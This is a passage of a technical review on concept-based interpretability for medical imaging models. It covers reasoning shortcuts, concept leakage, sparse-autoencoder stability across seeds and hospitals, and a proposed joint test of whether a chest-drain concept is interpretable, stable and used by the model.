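Concept labels are expensive, so some developers train on the diagnoses alone and hope that the right concepts emerge. Suppose a model has two concepts, "effusion" and "pneumothorax", and must label an X-ray abnormal if either is present. Each training image shows an effusion, a pneumothorax or neither. The model gets every label right if it scores both concepts 0 on normal images and at least one of them 1 on the others. Three pairs of scores work for images with an effusion and three for images with a pneumothorax, so nine sets of meanings fit the labels perfectly. Only one of the nine matches the concepts' names. In another, the "effusion" score is 1 for both diseases and the "pneumothorax" score is always 0.

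Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, study such cases, which they call reasoning shortcuts. (Unlike the shortcuts discussed so far, these need not involve a misleading cue in the image.) Let α be the function that turns the true concepts g into the model's concepts, β the model's rule for turning its concepts into a label, and β* the correct rule. Perfect training accuracy requires only that

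β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every combination g in the training data

When the model learns both α and β, errors in one can compensate for errors in the other. In the paper's main example, a model takes two handwritten digits and must output whether their sum is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. The model can map even digits to 0 and odd digits to 1, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but it gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one, a combination missing from the training data.

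They define a model as having the intended meaning if its concepts match the true ones, apart from their order and a one-to-one relabelling, and its rule takes this relabelling into account. They prove that the training data can guarantee this under certain assumptions. In their experiments, however, existing methods often failed to achieve it, even with several remedies combined.

Labelling the concepts helps a great deal. In the X-ray example, labels for effusion alone reduce the nine possible sets of meanings to two, and labels for both concepts leave only the right one. But *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, warns that concept labels do not remove every shortcut when the model also learns the rule. A model may recognise both digits correctly and still learn a rule that fails on new combinations.

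### Heart volumes of two millilitres

Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, found a medical case in which the training loss left the meaning of the concepts open. Cardiologists use ultrasound videos to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat:

EF = 100 × (filled volume − emptied volume) / filled volume

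A heart that holds 100 mL when full and 40 mL after contracting has an ejection fraction of 60%, and so does one that holds 2.0 mL and 0.8 mL. If the loss depends only on the ejection fraction, multiplying both volumes by the same number doesn't change the loss, so training can't determine their scale.

Their model estimates the two volumes from a video and computes the ejection fraction with this formula, with no other route to the output. They trained it on 7,460 videos from a public dataset and tested it on 1,276 others, with and without an extra loss for errors in millilitres:

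| | Trained on ejection fraction only | Volume loss added |
|---|---|---|
| Error in ejection fraction (points) | 6.89 | 7.30 |
| Error in filled volume | 89.8 mL | 25.8 mL |
| Error in emptied volume | 43.0 mL | 16.0 mL |
| Spread of filled volumes (true spread 45.7 mL) | 0.1 mL | 22.5 mL |

Without the volume loss, the model estimated the volume of every filled heart at between 1.6 and 2.0 mL, when the true average was 91.6 mL. Its ejection fractions were still about as accurate as those of a similar model without a bottleneck, which had an error of 7.13. Its volumes for the emptied hearts had a correlation of 0.63 with the true ones, so an analyst who checked only that correlation could have judged the concept valid. The model relied entirely on its two concepts, but a cardiologist could not have used their values to identify an enlarged heart.

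This is the opposite of leakage, since the scores contain too little information instead of too much. Han and Kim point out that the definition used by Bortolotti and colleagues would accept volumes in the wrong units, because rescaling is a one-to-one relabelling. They had first tried a penalty on the ratio of the two volumes, then noticed it was mathematically identical to their existing loss.

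The study is not evidence against bottleneck models trained with full concept labels, because the volume loss largely solved the problem. However, it raised the error in the ejection fraction by 0.4 points, and two of three training runs failed until the researchers halved the learning rate. The increase in error might differ in a better model, since a standard video network had an error of only 4.8.

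### Right scores from the wrong evidence

Even with labels for every concept, a score can be accurate for the wrong reason. Many people with a pacemaker have an enlarged heart, so a model could score "enlarged heart" correctly most of the time by detecting the pacemaker. Sinha and Zhang describe two kinds of evidence that this happens. In one study, heatmaps for individual concepts also covered irrelevant background. In another, researchers masked the part of the image that showed a concept, and the model still output values for it. A bottleneck model has to output a number for every concept, so the second result is a problem only if the score stays high. Masking is still the better test because heatmaps often miss the location of a finding.

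Correlations between concepts can also distort the diagnosis layer. *CLEAR* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model on 873,342 pairs of chest X-rays and reports. A language model split the reports into 368,294 short observations, such as "mild cardiomegaly". CLEAR measures how similar an X-ray is to each observation, uses the observations' text vectors to combine these scores into 4,096 numbers, and applies a linear classifier to them. Each diagnosis is therefore a weighted sum of observations with readable names.

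For an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened centre of the chest), the most heavily weighted observations mostly concerned atelectasis (partial lung collapse), because the two conditions were correlated in the training data. Refitting the classifier using only the 49,167 observations about the centre of the chest raised the AUC from 0.727 to 0.784. This demonstrates well what named concepts make possible, but it concerns a single diagnosis, and an older model without concepts had reached 0.896 before anyone trained a classifier on the same correlated labels.

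Three radiologists also rated the ten most important observations for each of 13 diagnoses. They judged 89.8% to be relevant to the diagnosis and none to be an artefact. However, they compared phrases with diagnoses, so their ratings do not show that a phrase's score responds to that finding in an X-ray. A reviewer raised this objection in the *Peer Review File* (2026), and the researchers agreed that the link between images and phrases is correlational rather than causal and is not tied to a location in the image.

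Some of the phrases would be hard to verify. The supplement to *CLEAR* lists additional concepts for a bottleneck version of the model, and many describe a finding as "worsened", which a single X-ray can't show. Another is "Right apical pneumothorax reduced with chest tube in place". A high score for that phrase could come from the pneumothorax, the chest tube or both.

### Fixing the links between concepts and diseases

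Rafferty and colleagues had a radiologist decide which concepts may count towards which disease. Their model, XpertCausal, follows the direction of cause and effect, from disease to finding. The probability of finding k, given the diseases a patient has, is

P(finding k) = 1 − (1 − λ_k) × Πⱼ (1 − η_jk)

where the product runs over those diseases, η_jk is the strength of the link from disease j to finding k, and λ_k covers all other causes. The radiologist's table sets η to zero for implausible pairs, and training adjusts the rest. Let the link from pneumothorax to absent lung markings be 0.7 and λ be 0.05. A patient with a pneumothorax then has the finding with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.715, and a patient without any linked disease has it with probability 0.05. If 5% of patients have a pneumothorax and no other disease is involved, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of pneumothorax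 when the markings are absent:

0.05 × 0.715 / (0.05 × 0.715 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.43

They compared four models on a dataset of 40,083 X-rays with reports:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| XpertCausal, with the radiologist's links | 0.797 |
| The same model with links learned from data | 0.763 |
| Bottleneck model with a decision tree | 0.736 |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.683 |

In this experiment, making the model interpretable did not reduce its accuracy. The radiologist's table was useful because the model that learned its own links got at least one wrong. One of its strong links, at 0.46, went from pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) to "unremarkable", which describes a normal X-ray.

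The table controls only the step from concepts to diseases. All three concept models use the same image network to score the concepts, and nothing prevents its score for "absent lung markings" from responding to a drain. Part of the advantage over the ordinary network may also come from the labels, because the concepts and diagnoses were taken from the same reports. One of the concepts strongly linked to pneumonia is "infection", which is almost the diagnosis itself. A single radiologist drew up the table, and the researchers have not yet tested the explanations with clinicians.

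*Beyond Explanation* (Thapa, Quest and colleagues, 2026) uses interventions to find and repair bad links automatically. The method maps an existing image model into the space of a medical vision-language model, scores a list of concepts there and trains a linear classifier on the scores. When the classifier gets an image wrong, an algorithm sets the most influential concepts to 0 or 1 until the prediction is right. The altered scores, paired with the correct diagnosis, then become extra training data for the classifier.

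In a test with 34 concepts for ultrasound images of ovarian masses, this raised accuracy from 74.0% to 75.3% on 644 images that differed from the training data. That is about eight more images classified correctly, and the AUC stayed at 0.839. On the other test set, of 164 images, accuracy stayed at 85%, compared with 89% for the original model without concepts. On a chest X-ray benchmark, accuracy rose from 57% to 59%.

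The algorithm can also make a shortcut worse, because it looks for any change that produces the right diagnosis and does not check whether the change is true of the patient. Suppose a classifier computes

logit of pneumothorax = 3 × drain + 1 × visible lung edge − 2

and misses an untreated patient, with scores of 0 and 1 and a logit of −1. The drain has the largest weight, so the algorithm sets it to 1. The logit rises to 2, and the classifier gets a new training example in which a patient with a drain has a pneumothorax. Clinicians reviewed interventions in the ultrasound study, and such a review would have to reject this one.

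### When image features bypass the concepts

Models that use only concepts often lose some accuracy, so developers are tempted to give the diagnosis layer the ordinary image features as well. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (Hu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that does this. On a set of skin-lesion images, an ordinary network was 99.1% accurate, a bottleneck model trained without concept labels 93.6%, and the combined model 99.0%.

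The combined model's concept scores are W_c f, where f is the list of image features and W_c a fixed table of weights. The final layer applies weights A to the features and B to the concept scores:

output = A f + B W_c f = (A + B W_c) f

A second model with the weights A + B W_c on the features and zero on the concepts would give the same output for every image. The concept scores therefore add no information that the features lack, and it is impossible to tell from the outputs on images alone how much of a diagnosis is due to the concepts. Correcting the concept scores would change the output of the first model but not the second. Hu and colleagues show a few cases in which a correction changed the diagnosis, so their model gives the concepts some weight, but the design does not guarantee this.

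This kind of bypass reduces the incentive for leakage, because information missing from the concept list can reach the diagnosis without being encoded in a concept score. Sinha and Zhang list several models that add a bypass for this purpose. However, the diagnosis may then no longer depend on the concepts.

Hu and colleagues also aimed for stability. Slight noise in an image can change which concepts rank highest, so they require that at least a share β of the top k concepts stay the same when the image changes by less than a set amount. With k = 5 and β = 0.8, for example, at least four of the top five must stay. To do this, they add random noise to the input, remove it with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images), and compute the concepts from the result.

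They tested this with small changes designed to mislead the model, measuring how far the list of concept scores moved relative to its length. When each pixel could change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, smoothing reduced the movement from 0.41 to 0.16 on the skin images, but only from 0.38 to 0.35 on retinal scans. Smoothing did not reduce accuracy. The test covers only a small part of semantic stability, noise on the same image.

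### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Requirement it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts | interpretability, by removing small differences between scores | accuracy, if the concept list is incomplete |
| Leakage penalty | interpretability, and more predictable corrections | accuracy; concept labels for the training images |
| Labels in physical units | interpretability of measurements | measurements by experts; 0.4 points of ejection fraction in the heart study |
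| Spatial supervision | interpretability, and probably stability between hospitals | experts must outline the findings |
| Causal graph | functional use, by limiting which concepts affect which disease | a specialist's time; no loss of accuracy in XpertCausal |
| Smoothing | stability under small changes to the image | extra computation |

Some of the accuracy lost by using hard concepts or a leakage penalty would not have carried over to new settings. In the example with two hospitals, removing the leak raises the diagnosis loss from 0.582 back to 0.693, but the lower loss depended on knowing which hospital the patient came from, which would not help at a third hospital. If the leaked information is real evidence of disease, it is better to add it to the list as a separate concept.

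Spatial supervision seems the most direct remedy for wrong grounding, because it penalises an "enlarged heart" score that is based on the pacemaker's battery under the collarbone. It is less useful when a "collapsed lung" score is based on a drain, because the drain lies across the lung and both are in the same region. As Han and Kim note, it also can't fix the scale of a measurement, since a model can use the right part of the heart and still wrongly report two millilitres.

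Labelling concepts in unusual cases is probably the best use of a developer's limited budget. For example, labels on a few hundred cases of untreated pneumothorax, and of drains in lungs that have re-expanded, would penalise any score that confuses drains with pneumothorax.

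## Can one medical imaging model meet all the requirements at once?

Suppose a developer tests 100 candidate concepts in a chest X-ray model. Clinicians can interpret 70 of them, 60 are stable, and the model uses 50. These pass rates leave open how many candidates meet all three requirements. The number can't exceed 50. It could also be 0, because 30 candidates fail on interpretability, 40 on stability and 50 on use, and those 120 failures are enough to give every candidate at least one. If the three properties were independent, the expected number would be

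100 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21

Testing the requirements in pairs narrows the range for how many candidates meet all three, but doesn't give the exact number. Suppose 42 candidates are both interpretable and stable, 35 are both interpretable and used, 30 are both stable and used, and t meet all three requirements. Then 50 − 35 − 30 + t candidates are used but neither interpretable nor stable, and 27 − t have none of the three properties. Neither count can be negative, so t is between 15 and 27. To find the exact number, the developer has to test the same candidates for all three properties. Separate pass rates would guarantee a large overlap only if they were very high. If 90 of the 100 candidates passed each test, at least 70 would pass all three.

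### Are stable features easier to interpret?

Some of the best evidence on this comes from Boltz-1, a model that predicts how proteins fold. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on its activations with three random seeds. They defined a feature's stability as its average cosine similarity to its matched partners in the other two SAEs. For each known biological concept in each of 21 layers, they picked the feature that matched the concept best. Across these 735 features, stability correlated with match quality (F1) at 0.51. In a broader group of 4,881 features, keeping only those with a stability of at least 0.5 nearly doubled the share that recovered a known concept.

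The researchers also gave a language model four stretches of protein that activated a feature and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. A feature passed if the language model was right at least half the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Of 141 features, 17 were stable and 17 passed, with 9 in both groups. If stability and passing were unrelated, we would expect about 2 features in both (17 × 17/141).

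However, most of the correlation of 0.51 comes from differences between types of concept:

| Type of concept | Mean F1 of the best features | Share that recurred in both other SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of amino acid | 0.84 | 56% |
| Local folding pattern | 0.67 | 16% |
| Biological function | 0.21 | 15% |

Within a type, the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19. Features for single amino acids are easy to find again and recognise, so they raise both measures. The odd-one-out test also favoured them. A simple rule that only compared the highlighted amino acids was right slightly more often than the language model, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with the language model also passed with the rule.

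This is the main reason to doubt that the result carries over to images, which have no set of 20 amino acids. The nearest equivalents in medical images may be the body part and the type of scan, which are common and obvious. A stability filter could keep the features for these and drop the one for chest drains. Similarly, with the proteins, the filter removed four of the five features linked to functional sites, including one that detected 9 of the 23 copies of a particular motif in the data. The evidence is also exploratory, because Jedryszek and Crook decided how often the 141 features should be active only after an earlier sample had shown no effect.

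In GPT-2, stability also depended on the type of feature, with unstable features concerning spelling more often than stable ones. The difference was large enough that a language model used by Gerasimov and colleagues could classify features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone, with 88% accuracy.

Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined both interpretability and stability on cancer scans in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*. They trained MedSAM further to outline tumours, then trained SAEs with 1,536 features on each of six layers and looked for signs that an outline was wrong. On prostate MRI scans, wrong outlines came with fewer active features and weaker activations. One feature, which they labelled "tumor", was strongly active in an example of a good outline and barely active in an example of a bad one. A small tumour might cause both a weak activation and a bad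 outline, so this pattern alone is not enough to identify what went wrong inside the model.

The researchers named a feature after an anatomical region or a tumour if its active area overlapped the area marked by experts with a Jaccard index of at least 0.5. Two radiologists then agreed with every label they saw. This is encouraging, but they saw only a selection of labels that had already passed the overlap test. Mixing in some wrong labels would have shown whether the radiologists would reject them.

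Ma and colleagues tested whether the warning signs were stable by training a failure detector on the features for one set of prostate scans and applying it unchanged to another set, Prostate158. The detector distinguished good outlines from bad ones with an AUC of 0.736, while measures of the model's confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The detector had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned from labelled failures, whereas the confidence measures involved no training. Ma and colleagues also tested only the detector as a whole. They did not check whether the "tumor" feature still responded to tumours in the new scans, or whether it would reappear with another seed.

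### Does the model use concepts that people can name?

A model might rely mostly on patterns that people have no words for, in which case the concepts it uses would tend to be ones clinicians can't interpret. Ma and colleagues report that some of the features that best predicted failures had no meaning for people. But the failure detector relied on those features, and the researchers did not test whether MedSAM uses them to draw its outlines.

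Microscope slides of tissue provide more direct evidence. A scanned slide is too large for a network to process at once, so a typical classifier cuts it into thousands of tiles, computes an activation for each, and takes a weighted average z. A linear layer with weights w turns z into a score for a class, such as a type of cancer. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, explain the score with a list of 989 terms, such as "signet ring cell". Their method, SCOPE, uses a vision-language model to give each term k a direction c_k, and approximates z by a sum of a few of these directions:

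minimise ‖Σ u_k c_k − z‖² + 2λ Σ u_k, with every u_k ≥ 0

A larger λ leaves fewer terms, and the default is about 25 per slide. The class score is then

score = Σ u_k (c_k·w) + remainder + b

where u_k (c_k·w) is the contribution of term k, the remainder covers what the terms fail to rebuild, and b is a constant.

This equation holds whatever the terms are. For example, if z = (2, 1), w = (1, 0) and b = 0, the score is 2. If the only term is "chest drain" with the direction (0.8, 0.6), its strength is 2.2, its contribution is 1.76 and the remainder is 0.24. If the only term is "collapsed lung" with the direction (0.6, 0.8), its strength is 2, its contribution is 1.2 and the remainder is 0.8. Both explanations add up to 2, so the sum is no evidence that either name is right.

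Lazard and colleagues checked the names against medical knowledge. They chose 11 tumour classes with a well-known appearance and had a language model summarise the terms that contributed most to each class. They then compared each summary with a description reviewed by a pathologist. SCOPE's summaries had an average F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.09 for randomly chosen terms. The same language model scored the summaries in a separate step, and its scores correlated closely with a pathologist's (0.87). The model might have identified the disease while writing the summaries and added textbook features, but the terms were also ranked far better than chance before any text was written.

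In the same study, a model without SCOPE's sparse sum relied on concept scores whose names were mostly wrong. Its final classifier received only these scores, each the plain similarity between an individual tile and a term. It classified slides well, with an AUC of 0.88, but its explanations scored 0.11, no better than random terms within the margin of error. Lazard and colleagues think that many related terms score high together, so the classifier can exploit this pattern without relying on the right terms. Replacing the plain similarities with sparse sums raised the explanation score to 0.47, and the AUC was 0.90. Making the concepts interpretable did not reduce accuracy here, so model use and interpretability need not conflict.

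The evidence on stability is mixed. The researchers trained every classifier from five random starts, but they mainly report how good the explanations were, and equally good explanations can use different concepts. On slides from another collection, the score for one type of lung cancer barely changed (0.518 to 0.522), but the score for a type of breast cancer fell from 0.524 to 0.310. The average score was 0.50 with the original vision-language model but 0.27 and 0.22 with two others, although all three models classified slides well.

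*SCALE* combines expert judgment with an intervention. Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, trained an SAE with 12,288 features on 141 million tiles. To change a slide from one class to another, such as normal to tumour, they pick the feature whose average activation differs most between the two classes, giving more weight to the tiles that matter most to the classifier. They then average the SAE strengths of the ten tiles that activate this feature most. The result is a prototype p, with which they change the strengths z of a tile:

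z′ = (1 − s)z + sp, with s = 0.9

The SAE turns z′ back into an activation, which is mixed with the original activation in a ratio of one to nine. An image generator creates a new tile from the mixture, and the original classifier scores the edited slide.

They tested nine such changes on 134 slides. The target class generally became more likely as they edited more tiles, but the amount of editing needed varied widely. For colon tissue, the probability of a tumour approached 1 after they edited about 6% of the tiles. For head and neck tumours without papillomavirus, they had to edit half the tiles before the probability of papillomavirus reached 0.5. Six pathologists also compared original and edited images without knowing which was which. In 58 of 60 readings, they found the edited image looked more like the target class.

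These are strong results for interpretability and use together, but they apply to the prototype. When Qin and colleagues changed only the selected feature, the images often had artefacts or unintended changes. A prototype contains everything its ten tiles have in common, possibly including one hospital's stain or scanner. Their random control edited different tiles but added the same concept, so it does not show how much another prototype would have moved the classifier. All slides came from one collection, The Cancer Genome Atlas, and they do not report retraining the SAE with another seed. Even if the selected feature recurred, the prototype might not, because it also depends on the strengths of thousands of other features.

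Other researchers had more success with single features. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, used an SAE that describes each tile with 30 active features. When they raised only a feature for lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell), their image generator added lymphocytes and the output of a downstream tumour classifier changed. Pathologists confirmed that the features corresponded to recognisable structures. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues used a different tissue model and generator from Qin and colleagues, and either difference could explain why single features worked better.

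### Does a stability filter discard features that the model uses?

Discarding unstable features seems to lose little on average, since removing stable features from GPT-2 did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues chose that ratio to make the comparison fair, because stable features were active more often (on 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones).

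Average error can hide the importance of a rare feature. Suppose a feature for an unusual tumour is active on one scan in 1,000. Deleting it would hardly change the average error, even if the patient's diagnosis depended on it. Features that contribute to accuracy are also not always stable. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* reports that, in a model of patients' clinical histories, the features that drove overall performance varied between random seeds.

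Two features from different runs can also point in similar directions without having the same effect on the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this by removing each feature of a matched pair and comparing how the output changes. For the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the share of pairs with a high cosine similarity. Reporting both would be good practice for medical models too, because it tests stability and use on the same features.

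*Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a test of whether a model uses a concept can mislead. The researchers studied Pillar-0, a vision-language model that summarises each chest CT scan in 1,152 numbers, or channels. For each of 18 findings, they ranked the channels by how well each separated scans with and without the finding, and built a probe from the best ten. On 1,564 new scans, the ten-channel probes had an average AUC of 0.798, about the same as probes that used all the channels (0.793). For "medical material", a label that presumably includes chest drains, the ten-channel probe did better than the full one (0.889 against 0.849).

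They then set a finding's ten channels to zero. The AUC for that finding fell by 0.0060 on average, and the AUC for other findings fell by 0.00003. They describe the first drop as about 20 times the second, although these figures give a ratio of 200, and conclude that the channels are necessary for the finding. But a drop of 0.006 means that the finding was still almost as easy to detect. If the probe in this test had used only those ten channels, every scan would have received the same score and the AUC would have fallen to 0.5. The probe must have used other channels, which evidently contained nearly all the same information. The ten channels are therefore specific to their finding but not necessary for it. The researchers also built this probe themselves, so the test can't show whether Pillar-0's own processing depends on the channels.

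The individual channels also have no clear names. Nine of the ten channels for calcium in artery walls are also among the ten for calcium in the arteries of the heart, and channel 897 is on the lists for five findings. The names therefore apply to combinations of channels.

At a second hospital, the average AUC of the ten-channel probes fell to 0.686. The AUC of probes using all the channels fell by about the same amount, so selecting ten channels did not cause the drop. Selecting channels separately at each hospital and comparing the lists would test stability more directly.

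### What the theoretical limits imply

Two mathematical results can seem to make the whole project hopeless. One concerns whether an algorithm can find the right concepts without labels. Suppose two independent properties, a and b, vary from image to image according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new properties:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent, with the same normal distribution, and one can recover a and b from them. Any process that generates images from a and b can therefore be rewritten to generate exactly the same images from u and v. An algorithm cannot determine which pair is the real one, however many images it is given. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved more generally that unsupervised learning can't identify independent factors without assumptions about the model or the data.

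SAEs assume that few features are active at a time. If an image contains only a drain, so that a = 1 and b = 0, then u and v are both 0.71. Describing this image takes one feature with the original pair and two with the new one, so training an SAE would favor the original. Sparsity is not always enough to identify the right pair, since the SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues often failed to recover known directions that lay in one plane. But either labels or edited images can identify it. The theorem limits how an analyst can find candidate concepts, but the analyst can still test a candidate afterwards.

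The other result is about simplicity. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates the model f, and measures a function's complexity by K, the length of the shortest program that computes it. If K(g) is less than K(f), the two functions must differ for some input. If they agreed everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

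The theorem does not show how often the two differ. A simple rule might match a classifier on every X-ray except one. Rao also proves that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for some inputs. Program length is also a rough measure of what people understand, since a long list of familiar findings can be easier to follow than a short program.

The theorem does not apply to single concepts, mainly because a concept does not replace the model. A drain direction only has to mean "chest drain", keep that meaning and affect the output. Rao's limit becomes relevant when a short list of concepts is meant to account for every output, as in SCOPE. When Lazard and colleagues dropped the remainder and classified slides from the named terms alone, the average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, a small error of the kind the theorem requires.

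A concept can meet all three requirements at once, and neither result shows otherwise. For example, if a network has one unit that is active exactly when an X-ray shows a drain, and the network's output depends on that unit, then the unit meets all three. Experiments are needed to find out whether large medical models contain many such concepts.

### What medical imaging studies have tested

The table compares 19 studies of medical images. A dash marks a requirement that the study's main results do not address.

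| Study | Interpretability | Semantic stability | Functional use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wesp and colleagues | organ labels, AI judge | – | – |
| Haque and colleagues | radiology reports | – | – |
| Dasdelen and colleagues | expert review | – | – |
| *Glyph* | AI judge | other hospitals | – |
| Maksudov and colleagues | overlap with marked disease | two collections | – |
| Mollapour and colleagues | overlap with reference regions | added dates and logos | – |
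| Nicolson | labelled examples | layers and positions | gradients |
| Nakka | overlap with marked findings | – | deletion |
| Bouzid and colleagues | automated names | – | steering |
| Mall and colleagues | labelled findings | – | steering |
| Fel, Kowal and colleagues | names from AI agents | – | training with a penalty |
| Dong and colleagues | concept labels | – | corrections |
| Rafferty and colleagues | concept labels | – | built in |
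| Han and Kim | volumes in millilitres | – | built in |
| Hu and colleagues | – | noise in the image | built in, with a bypass |
| Ma and colleagues | overlap, two radiologists | unseen scans, for the detector | – |
| Qin and colleagues | six pathologists | – | edited images |
| Lazard and colleagues | known tumour features | new starts, second collection | contributions to the score |
| Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues | labelled findings | second hospital | deletion, for a probe |

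Three studies have an entry in every column, but each has a serious gap. Nicolson concluded that the scores for clinical concepts in the melanoma classifier were not interpretable. Lazard and colleagues checked whether explanations stayed good but not whether the same concepts came back, and they did not change any concept in an image. Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues deleted channels but measured the effect on their own probe. None of the 19 studies counts how many individual candidates pass all three tests.

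These studies leave out stability more often than any other requirement. It is easy to test, at least for repeated analyses of one model, because training another SAE takes only computing time.

### A joint test for the chest drain

A developer could carry out such a count on a pneumothorax classifier. The thresholds below are judgment calls, but it is important that the developer writes them down before seeing any results.

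1. **Fix the candidates.** Train an SAE on one layer and draw 100 features at random from those active on at least 0.5% of held-out X-rays. If the drain feature is not among them, add the best match to a drain label and report it separately.
2. **Collect the images.** Two hospitals each supply X-rays with a drain and a pneumothorax, with only one of them, and with neither.
3. **Refit with several seeds.** Train five more SAEs. A candidate is stable under refitting if at least four of them contain a feature with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more and nearly the same scores on a shared set of X-rays.
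4. **Name blind at two hospitals.** Follow the blind naming procedure described earlier, and have the readers use each description to sort 40 new images, half of which activate the feature. The candidate is interpretable if they get at least 30 right, which would happen by guessing about once in 900 attempts. Its meaning is stable across hospitals if the two descriptions also agree on a shared set of images, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.6.
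5. **Intervene with controls.** Replace the candidate's strength with its value from a real X-ray of the opposite kind and record the change in the pneumothorax score. The model uses the candidate if the change is larger than for 99% of 1,000 random directions, each moved by the same distance. Repeat this with the matched features from the other SAEs, so that the feature that recurs is also the one that affects the output.
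6. **Report the overlap.** Count a candidate as stable only if it passes both the refits and the comparison between hospitals, and publish the number of candidates in every combination.

With the pass rates from the beginning, the result might look like this:

| Requirements met | Candidates |
|---|---|
| All three | 24 |
| Interpretable and stable, not used | 20 |
| Interpretable and used, not stable | 12 |
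| Stable and used, not interpretable | 6 |
| Interpretable only | 14 |
| Stable only | 10 |
| Used only | 8 |
| None | 6 |

The 24 candidates that meet all the requirements are slightly more than the 21 expected if the requirements were independent. With 100 candidates, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 33%, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The six unnamed candidates that are stable and used are worth examining, because any of them could be an unrecognised shortcut.

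Naming the candidates takes the most labor. If two readers at each hospital sort 40 images for each of 100 candidates, they make 16,000 judgments, which takes about 22 hours at five seconds each. A developer with less time from radiologists could run the refits and interventions first and have radiologists name only the candidates that pass both. The developer could still count the candidates that meet all three requirements, but not the interpretable candidates that the model ignores.
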